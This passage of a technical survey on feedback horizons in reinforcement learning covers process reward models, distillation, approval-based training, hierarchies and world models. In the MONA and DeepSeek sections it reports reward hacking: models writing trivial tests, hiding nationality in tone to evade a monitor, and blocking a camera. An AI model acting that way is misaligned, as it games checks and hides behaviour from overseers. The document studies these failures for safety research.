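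A language model could write the potential function instead of the engineer. The knowledge would come from the human text the model trained on, and the theorem would still guarantee that the added rewards don't change which policy is best. But the model would have to rank two half-finished drafts of the accounting software correctly, which is harder than stating that good software passes its tests.

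An engineer's hints use almost no FLOP, so if they work, the training run needs less compute, and a forecast can count that saving even though the knowledge came from a human. This only works if someone has the knowledge. Programmers can write hundreds of useful tests for accounting software before the first attempt. But when a company or research programme takes years to succeed, even experts may disagree halfway through about whether it is on course, and a potential function based on their guesses could slow learning.

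## Experiments on step-by-step feedback for language models

An engineer who adds rewards along the way has to decide in advance what counts as progress. For language models, a second model can learn to judge progress from examples. This second model, called a process reward model, scores each step of an attempt. A step is usually one line of a written solution. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole attempt. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer.

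### One wrong line

A bakery bakes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 38 rolls and packs the rest in bags of two. Asked how many bags it fills, a model writes:

1. 5 × 12 = 60 rolls
2. 60 − 38 = 32 rolls left
3. 32 ÷ 2 = 16 bags

The right answer is 11. Line 2 is wrong, and line 3 correctly divides the wrong number.

Under outcome supervision, the only feedback is that the answer 16 is wrong. The policy gradient makes all three lines less probable, and line 1 becomes more probable again only because it also appears in attempts that pass. Under process supervision, a labeller marks line 1 as correct and line 2 as wrong, so training can make only line 2 less probable. Labellers often stop at the first mistake, so they don't have to decide how much credit line 3 deserves.

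To build a process reward model, engineers collect many labelled solutions and train a language model to predict the label at the end of each line. The trained model gives the probability that each line of a new solution is correct. The product of these probabilities can serve as a score for the whole solution. If the three lines above get 0.98, 0.05 and 0.60, the score is 0.03. A correct solution with 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 scores 0.90.

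The simplest way to use step-by-step scores is to generate many solutions with a model and pick the highest-scoring one. This improves the answers but doesn't train the model. The scores can also serve as rewards during training, and only this use shortens the model's feedback horizon.

### People as labellers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by a vote among them, weighted by the reward model's scores where there was one.

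| Training | Reward model in the vote | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error on final answers | none | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | none | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
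| Imitation, then process reward model | process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The methods in the last two rows also used the reward model during training. With the process reward model, the language model generated 96 candidates for each line, continued from the highest-scoring one, and was then trained on the finished solutions.

Step labels made little difference to the share of right answers. They improved the reasoning more, but annotators checked only 200 solutions per model, so small differences in the last column mean little. One model reached the right answer to a question about face masks after writing that there are "2 days in a day". Rewarding only the final answer encourages such solutions.

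The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model because it had largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions after each line agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad line is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The comparison somewhat favours the process reward model, because its training started from the outcome reward model's parameters.

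Step labels had a clearer advantage on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a more difficult data set. They built their reward models from GPT-4. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it picked a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

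These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process reward model provided the labels instead of humans, and all the small reward models in a comparison were trained on the same solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every data size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Choosing mainly convincing but wrong solutions to label made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

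That factor of 2.6 applies to the number of labels the judge needs. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that writes the solutions, so a forecaster can't use their results to estimate how much experience a learner would save.

### Labels from repeated completion

Human labels are expensive, and few people could grade every edit in a long software project. A computer can instead label each step by finishing the attempt many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. In the bakery problem, seven of eight continuations from the end of line 1 might reach the correct answer of 11. From the end of line 2, perhaps one of eight does, when the model notices and corrects the mistake. This drop identifies line 2 as the bad step.

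This is the restart method from the discussion of value functions, with a reward model trained to predict the results. Labelling takes a lot of compute, because eight continuations from every line of a ten-line solution require generating about as much text as 40 full attempts. But once trained, the reward model can score a new solution by reading it once.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used automatic labels both to choose among solutions and to train the model that writes them. It reports that these labels correlate strongly with human labels. But the automatic labels come from repeatedly completing a solution from a given line, and the chance of success also depends on which model finishes it. A label can therefore be wrong if a strong model recovers from a false line or a weak one fails after a correct line.

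Later tests showed that a judge trained on Math-Shepherd's labels can do poorly on hard problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports scores on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on those labels scored 62.5 out of 100 on grade-school problems but only 7.7 on olympiad-level ones.

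### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, noted that automatic step scores had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2 per cent over outcome rewards. They argued that earlier work was wrong to reward each step by the chance of success after it, because a useless step then gets a high reward whenever the position was already good. They instead reward the change in that chance, which is the advantage from Jia and colleagues' theorem.

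The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the learner itself does, the step rewards add nothing, because the policy gradient already rewards actions by their advantage. Setlur and colleagues therefore use another policy, called the prover. It may be another model, or the same model with several tries and a perfect check on the answers. If one try succeeds with probability p, then K tries succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a good step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3:

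| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 try | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 tries | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 tries | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prover with 32 tries is so strong that it succeeds after almost any step, so its results don't distinguish good steps from useless ones. A very weak prover's results don't either, because it fails after every step.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, progress rewards matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with five to six times fewer samples and led to a final accuracy more than six percentage points higher. The learners were Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters, and the smaller model was the best prover for both. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to exploration. When an attempt starts well and then fails, outcome rewards discourage the whole attempt, but progress rewards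 still encourage the good start.

This is one of the few direct measurements of how much training a learner saves, but it counts only training iterations. It leaves out the compute needed to build the judge, which requires many solutions and continuations from the prover. That compute matters less if one judge is used throughout a long training run.

If a solution has ten lines and the judge scores every one, Cotra's multiplier would fall tenfold, so a five- or sixfold saving is fairly close to what her formula predicts. But the solutions were short, so the result doesn't show whether the saving keeps growing when an attempt has thousands of steps. It also doesn't show whether a judge can measure progress as well in a software project.

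### Why DeepSeek left step scores out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, showed that a model could improve substantially without step rewards. The company trained R1-Zero by trial and error, starting from a pretrained language model. It rewarded the model for correct final answers or working code, which a program checked, and for using the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent.

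The run had 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Late in training, an attempt could be up to 65,536 tokens long, which would take a person about four hours to read if a token is three-quarters of a word. Outcome-only training can therefore work even when some feedback comes only after several hours' worth of reading, although most attempts were shorter than the limit.

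DeepSeek's report also lists process reward models among its failed early attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one small step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole process.

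Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Suppose a process reward model gave one point for every correct line. The learner could write "5 × 12 = 60" fifty times and collect fifty points, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. Progress rewards remove this incentive because repeating a line doesn't improve the chance of success. But every learned judge makes some mistakes, and training makes the lines that the judge overrates more common.

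Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from there. The models being trained merely rephrased the question, which earned reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

Reward hacking can occur with outcome scores as well as step scores. DeepSeek rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes. For general conversation, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to hacking. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports automatic checks more than it supports late feedback. If a program can reliably test the accounting software every ten minutes, most of these objections don't apply.

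R1-Zero's success also depended on the model solving some problems correctly from the start. If a model solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success 93 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups include a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Step feedback can still help when every attempt in a group fails, which is more likely on long projects. DeepSeek's scores show that outcome rewards were enough for these problems, but not how many of the 5.3 million attempts better feedback might have made unnecessary.

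### Judges that learn steps from verdicts

The September 2026 paper on inducing process supervision reduces the cost of step labels by removing them from training. Its method, TIPS, trains a judge to check steps by rewarding only its prediction of the final result. The judge also labels every step, but these labels never affect the reward directly.

The fairest comparison uses the same model, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters, for every method:

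| Training of the judge | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Step labels from repeated completion (SCAN) | 61.7 |
| Verdicts on 3,200 attempts, earlier method (AutoPSV) | 28.6 |
| Verdicts on 197,000 attempts, same earlier method | 45.3 |
| Verdicts on 3,200 attempts, TIPS | 77.7 |

TIPS used about a sixtieth as much data as the earlier method and scored 32 points higher. The score of a Qwen3 version designed to write longer thoughts rose from 60.3 to 85.2. A larger model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, although it started from a different base model.

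When the judge had to give its labels immediately, without writing out its thoughts first, the same kind of training improved its score by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9. The effect of training also depends on the base model. One older model got better at predicting results, but its step judgements improved at first and then got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut.

A better judge doesn't necessarily improve the answers much. When the judge with longer thoughts chose among eight solutions to each problem, average accuracy was 72.8 per cent before TIPS training and 73.3 per cent after. A majority vote reached 67.8 per cent. These tests don't measure what a learner would save if it trained on the judge's scores.

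For agents that search the web or use software, a step is usually a whole turn, meaning one message or action before the environment responds. On AgentProcessBench, the judge has to find the first wrong turn. TIPS raised the accuracy of the same four-billion-parameter thinking model from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, and then no single turn is clearly wrong. For example, if the accounting program never checks when the client's tax year ends, all 6,000 edits might look reasonable.

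### A signal for every token

A teacher model can give more detailed feedback than a score per line. In ordinary distillation, a smaller student model imitates solutions the teacher wrote. DeepSeek used R1 to improve several smaller models this way, and they outperformed their original instruction-tuned versions. But imitation doesn't show the student how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes.

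In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores every token. The signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives "32" a probability of 0.4 in line 2 of the bakery problem and the teacher gives it 0.001, the signal is about −6. Line 3 gets a signal near zero because both models give "16" a high probability once "32" has been written. The teacher thus identifies the wrong number without finishing the solution or checking the answer.

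Labelling with a teacher model can save a lot of compute, at least in theory. A teacher ten times the student's size uses about ten times as many FLOP to read an attempt as the student used to write it. Labelling ten lines by repeated completion takes about as much compute as writing 40 attempts, or four times what the teacher uses. A forecast should count this saving only if a suitable teacher already exists. Otherwise, the total should include the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation saves more compute for later models than for the first one.

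Self-distillation doesn't need a larger teacher model. The model makes an attempt, receives feedback on it, and then recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt with the feedback in its context. If the model wrote that 32 rolls were left and the feedback gives the correct number as 22, "32" becomes much less probable, and the model can learn from the change in probability. Feedback consisting only of the word "wrong" would help less, because it doesn't identify the line with the error.

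In the accounting project, an examiner's note that one invoice is off by a penny might help the model trace the error to edit 212. The note would still arrive only after a hundred hours, so self-distillation would reduce the number of attempts needed to find the rounding error, but not the length of each attempt. It also relies on the model to interpret the feedback correctly. If the model traced the error to the wrong edit, it would learn to avoid that edit instead.

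### Approval before the result is known

In approval feedback, an overseer scores each action by how useful it is likely to be for the rest of the task. The learner maximises only the immediate score, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. Any planning must therefore come from the overseer's judgement.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studthe use of approval as a safety measure. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes more than one step, such as making a later evaluation easier and then exploiting it. If later rewards don't affect the training of the first action, the agent has no incentive to make the evaluation easier.

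In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the code's score was the share of tests it passed. The model was prompted to write bad solutions so that training had something to improve.

Both versions of training used the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the code's later success. The model therefore learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on a separate set of good tests. Later rewards made credit assignment worse here because the first action, writing the tests, could corrupt them.

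In the second experiment, a model had to remove the nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model rewrote applications in a subtly different tone for different nationalities, which the monitor missed. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality and were about as accurate as the remaining information allowed.

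Both tasks had only two steps. For a longer one, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. The approval scores came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the solution. With accurate scores, the agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly, while agents that optimised over longer horizons blocked the camera. With noisy scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

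The safety gain depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time in a form that influenced the frozen model. Approval must therefore be based on predictions instead of observed results, which rules out labeling steps by repeatedly completing the task from each one.

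The overseer needs to see why a step is good but doesn't need to be able to carry out the whole plan, since it is often easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that top players first took for a mistake. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move. The researchers expect some loss of performance in general, and did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

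Approval also can't prevent hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which increases the number of judgements. If a person spent ten seconds on each of the accounting program's 6,000 edits, one attempt would take almost 17 hours to grade. Training over thousands of attempts would require a second model to do most of the grading, and the model being trained could then exploit the grader's mistakes.

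## Experiments on splitting a task into subtasks

An overseer who cannot grade each of the accounting program's 6,000 edits might be able to grade 60 finished components of 100 edits each. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task this way. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask, and a low-level policy chooses the actions within it.

### Skills and goals

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a general definition of a reusable skill, which they call an option. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) An option has three parts:

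- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state

In their example, a robot can start the option "open the door" only where there is a door. The option's policy makes the robot reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the high-level policy can learn to choose among skills and single actions with much the same algorithms.

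In a goal-setting hierarchy, the high-level policy chooses a goal state rather than a skill from a list, and the low-level policy tries to reach it. For a walking robot, the goal might be a spot two metres ahead. At every step, the low-level policy gets a reward equal to minus the remaining distance, so its feedback is immediate even if the task has only one reward, at the end. The high-level policy sets a new goal every few steps and learns from the task's own rewards. SHARSA, the two-level method that Park and colleagues used on simulated robots, also uses subgoals.

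### What the split can save

Suppose a task takes 10,000 steps and gives feedback only once, at the end. Splitting it into subtasks of 100 steps leaves 100 high-level decisions. If something can recognise when a subtask is complete, the low-level policy gets feedback 100 times per attempt instead of once, and each piece of feedback concerns only the last 100 steps.

The high-level policy makes 100 choices. In the simplified case where each contributes independently to the score, it needs 100 times as many attempts as it would if each choice were scored separately. For a policy that chooses every step, the factor is 10,000. But each attempt still takes 10,000 steps, and feedback on the plan comes no earlier.

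These savings depend on three conditions. First, the subtasks must recur, or the agent has to learn 100 different skills, each from one example per attempt. Second, it must be possible to tell when a subtask is complete, which is easy for a function with good tests but hard for a clear explanation in the user manual. Third, solving the subtasks well must solve the whole task. A ledger can pass its own tests and still round amounts in a way that makes the tax return wrong.

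### Rooms that repeat

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much repeated structure in a task can lower a bound on regret, the learner's total shortfall in reward. They divide the states into regions, such as the rooms of a building, and treat two regions as equivalent if their rewards and the effects of actions match. An earlier bound grows in proportion to the number of states, S. For a learner that knows the structure, M√K replaces S, where M is the number of states in the largest region, including the states just beyond its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of region.

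In a building with 1,000 rooms of ten positions each, where the rooms come in five kinds and have at most two exits, S is 10,000, M is 12 and M√K is about 27. Regret in these bounds grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes needed for a given average shortfall drops by a factor of (10,000/27)², or roughly 140,000. If all the rooms were different, the factor would still be about 700, because the learner knows that each action can lead to only a few nearby states. These are ratios between upper bounds, so the real savings could be quite different.

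Both bounds depend on episode length in the same way, so the saving comes entirely from having fewer different things to learn, not from a shorter wait for feedback.

*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an agent that learns both levels at once. When the total reward is at most 1 and the task is to reach a goal, the bound on the number of episodes equals the bound for the non-hierarchical version divided by the number of high-level states. In a house where the four rooms are the high-level states, the bound is a quarter as large. Both bounds grow with the square of the task's full length.

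Learning both levels at once is also difficult because the consequences of a high-level choice change as the low-level policy improves. Jonsson and colleagues therefore assume, roughly, that a low-level policy that scores almost perfectly on its subtask also ends up in nearly the right places and earns nearly the right reward on the main task. An accounting component that passes 99 per cent of its tests but corrupts the database in the remaining cases would violate this assumption.

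The exits also matter, because the value of leaving a room by a particular door depends on what lies beyond it. The agent may therefore need a separate skill for each door. Wen and colleagues show that planning takes little computation if there are few exits and few distinct kinds of room, and that the plan can be exactly optimal if the agent can be sure which exit each skill leads to. A software component that the rest of the program uses through only two or three functions resembles a room with few doors. In both analyses, however, the agent is given the boundaries of the rooms in advance.

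### Four tasks for a robot ant

Earlier experiments had shown large gains from hierarchy without explaining them. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports that hierarchical agents needed three to five times fewer interactions than ordinary ones in one set of navigation tasks, and investigates which part of a hierarchy produces the gains.

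The experiments compared hierarchical agents with ordinary ones at controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, and push a small block to a target, both with and without a maze. After ten million steps, the hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while the ordinary agents had made almost no progress. Hierarchy might help an agent learn from its experience, because the high-level policy makes fewer decisions and chooses positions instead of joint movements. Or it might help the agent explore, because a robot that heads for a random position gets further than one that moves its joints at random.

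To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent took 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. With three-step returns, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. An ordinary agent could therefore learn the behaviour once it had good experience.

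They then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one ordinary agent on the task and another to reach random positions, and switches between them at random while collecting experience.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five ordinary agents on the task and regularly hands control to one of them at random.

Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse at pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at pushing the block out of the way. Both methods did better when an agent kept control for several steps at a time.

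In experiments that varied the interval between goals during training, letting the high-level policy learn over more than one step helped, but longer intervals brought no clear further gain. If a shorter chain of decisions were the main benefit, longer intervals should have helped more.

Most of the gain on these tasks therefore came from better exploration and from n-step returns, which can be used without a hierarchy. This makes it risky to add a separate saving for hierarchy to the savings from other techniques. A language model that already solves some problems through pretraining also has less need for better exploration. But Nachum and colleagues tested only a few designs and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks, where reuse should help most. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an advantage from hierarchical credit assignment alone,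 without the benefits of exploration, generalization and transfer.

### Longer games and rarer rewards

NetHack is a dungeon game in which successful episodes often last 10,000 to 100,000 steps. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents on it for 30 billion steps, whereas earlier hierarchical agents had typically trained on millions. Their agent has one option rewarded for scoring points and another rewarded for regaining health. A controller learns which option to run and for how long.

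The hierarchical agent with separate subtask rewards clearly outscored three alternatives, which all performed about equally: an ordinary agent trained on points, an ordinary agent trained on a mixture of points and health, and a hierarchical agent trained on points alone. Adding health to an ordinary agent's reward discourages it from fighting, because fighting reduces its health. The hierarchical agent with separate rewards can run away to heal and then return to the fight. Dividing the agent into two levels was not enough by itself, since the hierarchical agent trained on points alone did no better than the ordinary agents.

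The benefit of the hierarchy depended heavily on the task. Ordinary agents solved all the standard versions of a maze benchmark given enough training. In a harder maze, where the agent first had to move away from the goal, the hierarchical agent succeeded about 70 per cent of the time and the others never did, so a single multiplier can't describe both cases. The researchers also supplied most of the subtask rewards, although on two smaller games a version that discovered its own rewards reached a similar final score more slowly.

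In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf et al., 2025), an agent discovered its skills from recordings. A neural network first learned to predict the movements of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels. A second network then learned to steer the first by changing its internal activations. The changes it learned correspond to skills such as "go to blue", and it switched between them where the experts had changed goals.

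The test tasks had longer sequences in new orders and gave one reward at the end if the agent completed the whole sequence. When the pretrained network chose individual movements, it succeeded in about one attempt in a million, and ordinary trial and error did not improve it. The agent that chose among the discovered skills reached a high success rate, while every other method compared failed to learn within a million episodes.

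One of those alternatives bears on Nachum and colleagues' conclusion. It could also steer the network, but had to make a new choice at every step. It failed to learn despite a high initial success rate, so poor exploration was not the cause. Here the shorter chain of decisions does seem to have helped with credit assignment. The experiments used a small grid world and a simulated ant, on tasks built from the same subgoals as the recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage.

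### When short pieces hide the difference

Splitting a task can also remove the information a learner needs. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* with three small examples in which an agent learns from fixed recordings cut into pieces shorter than the task.

Suppose an agent turns left or right, takes 100 identical steps, and then receives a reward of 1 if it turned left and 0 if it turned right. If it trains only on 100-step pieces that begin after the turn, every piece looks the same, so the agent can't learn that left is better no matter how much data it has. In a variant, the two turns lead through different states, but the agent's description of its surroundings omits the difference until after the piece has ended.

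The remaining example has a misleading reward. At each of 101 steps, the agent can take a greedy action that earns 1 or a patient action that earns nothing. If it takes even one greedy action, it receives a single penalty of, say, 1,000 at the end. An agent that counts only the rewards before the penalty will be greedy throughout and finish with −899, while an agent that is always patient finishes with 0. The accounting program might fail in a similar way if this year's tax rates were hard-coded to finish each component sooner and the examiner then tested the program on next year's accounts.

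Nidadala and Guthi include n-step returns and hierarchies in their definition of horizon reduction, but their proofs require that the learner never connects a piece of the task to what comes after it. If the state records which way the agent turned, or whether it was ever greedy, the prediction at the end of an n-step return can carry the final result back to the earlier piece. An agent that acts for itself would also discover the penalty if its training includes the full return.

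The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure. It doesn't oppose horizon reduction in general. The practical lesson for engineers is to keep judging some complete attempts and to make sure each subtask's starting state records earlier commitments. Forecasters then still have to count the compute used by full-length attempts.

### Subtasks in words

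A language model can write its own list of subtasks, drawing on what people have written about similar projects. *HiPER* (2026) trains language-model agents to plan and act at two separate levels, for tasks where an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens before any meaningful feedback. The planning level sets a subgoal, which guides the agent's actions over several turns. The method outperformed every method it was compared with, on two benchmarks and with models of different sizes. This is evidence that explicit subgoals can improve training, but the benchmark scores don't measure how many fewer attempts a learner would need on a hundred-hour project.

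Iterated amplification applies decomposition to judgements. Suppose a person has to decide whether the accounting software is ready for release. They split the question into smaller ones, such as whether the ledger balances and whether the tax rates are current, have a model answer them, and combine the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, much as a game-playing program can learn from the results of its own search. In the next round, the improved model answers the parts of a larger question.

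If the model starts with questions that would take a person six minutes, and each round combines ten answers, it reaches one-hour questions after one round and hundred-hour questions after three. Training never has to wait for a hundred-hour result. But if the final judgement depends on 100 small answers, each right 98 per cent of the time, and one mistake spoils it, the judgement will be right only 13 per cent of the time, so the person combining the answers has to catch most of the errors.

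Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and tested it on small algorithmic problems with a known way to split them into subtasks. Those tests can't show whether a judgement about a company's strategy can be split into questions that someone can answer separately.

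## Experiments on practising in a learned simulation

Even with the accounting project split into subtasks, the agent still needs full attempts, which take a hundred hours each. It can replace some of them with practice in a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. If the agent feeds each predicted state back in as the current state, it gets a sequence of predicted steps, called a rollout, without acting in the real environment. The policy then trains on these "imagined" steps as if they had happened.

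The world model has a very short feedback horizon because each step in the real environment shows whether the model's last prediction was right, even when the attempt earns no reward until the end.

### One training cycle

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe an agent called DreamerV3. The journal Nature published a later version in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. The agent consists of a world model, a policy and a value function, which all learn while it plays:

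1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences of 64 steps. It compresses each image into a short code, then learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. It must also reconstruct the image from the code, which forces the code to keep the details.
3. Starting from stored states, the policy and the world model generate rollouts of 15 steps, using only codes.
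4. The value function estimates the return from the end of each rollout. The algorithm combines this estimate with the predicted rewards into λ-returns.
5. The value function trains on these returns, and the policy learns from them through the policy gradient.

In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, a 15-step rollout covers 0.75 seconds. Suppose the value function predicts a return of 3.0 at the start of a rollout and 3.5 at the end, with no reward in between. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the plain 15-step return is 0.997^15 × 3.5, or about 3.35. The agent therefore learns that these steps were about 0.35 better than expected, even though it received no reward during them.

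Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond. A 15-step rollout covers almost none of that, so DreamerV3 still depends on bootstrapping to learn about distant rewards.

### Why the rollouts are short

Suppose a world model predicts a robot's position one step ahead with an error of 1 millimetre. In a rollout, each prediction starts from the previous one, so its error carries over. If the errors simply add up, the total is 15 millimetres after 15 steps and 100 millimetres after 100. But a robot that is slightly off balance tends to tip further. If the existing error also grows by 10 per cent per step, the total is 32 millimetres after 15 steps and 138 metres after 100.

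Training can make the errors worse, because the policy learns to choose actions that the world model overrates, and these may lead to states for which the model has no data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, found that a model's error increased as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, although less so when the model had more data. They therefore started many short rollouts from real states instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task, so the length of a rollout no longer depends on the length of the task.

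They also derived a limit on how far the real return can fall short of the return estimated with k-step rollouts. Rearranged, it is

2R_max/(1 − γ) × (γ^k × ε_π/(1 − γ) + k × ε_m)

where R_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the current policy. Longer rollouts reduce the first term in the brackets, because more of the predicted behaviour comes from the current policy, but they also add more model error. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the limit is lowest at about 70 steps if ε_m is 0.05 and at 11 steps if it is 0.09. Above 0.1, it is best not to use the model at all.

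In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derived a similar limit with separate terms for errors about states and errors about rewards. It held in all 525 of their test cases but was typically about 65 times larger than the actual gap. It also requires that γ times the factor by which small differences grow each step be less than 1. With γ = 0.997, differences may grow by at most 0.3 per cent per step, so the limit doesn't cover the tipping robot. They also proved that averaging over many rollouts removes random errors in the predicted rewards but not a consistent bias. Averaging doesn't remove consistent bias from other early signals either.

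### Search followed by imitation

An agent can also use a model to look ahead before it acts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searched with the exact rules of the game, while its successor MuZero learned a model to search with. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, and at each position it follows the action with the highest value of

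Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found after that action, P is the probability the policy gives it, N is the total number of times the search has tried any action from that position, and n is the number of times it has tried that action. The factor c sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the value function estimates the result, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

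Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. The search examines 50 continuations and finds that A loses a piece five moves later, so only 10 of them start with A and 40 start with B. The policy is then trained to match these proportions, giving A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. This target is available as soon as the search ends, even if the game lasts another hundred moves. A better policy improves the next search, which produces better targets. This loop is an example of expert iteration, in which a network repeatedly learns to imitate a slower, stronger procedure.

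The quality of the search is still limited by its value estimates at the end of each sequence of moves it considers, and those estimates depend on real results. AlphaZero played 21 million games during training. Ye and colleagues calculate that a professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

### Two hours of Atari

Ye and colleagues modified MuZero to learn from much less data and called the result EfficientZero. They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives an agent about two hours of play per game, as much practice as the human tester had. A score of 0 per cent matches random play and 100 per cent matches the tester.

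| Agent | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (no world model) | about 925 hours | 220% | 96% |
| SPR (no world model) | 2 hours | 70% | 42% |
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |

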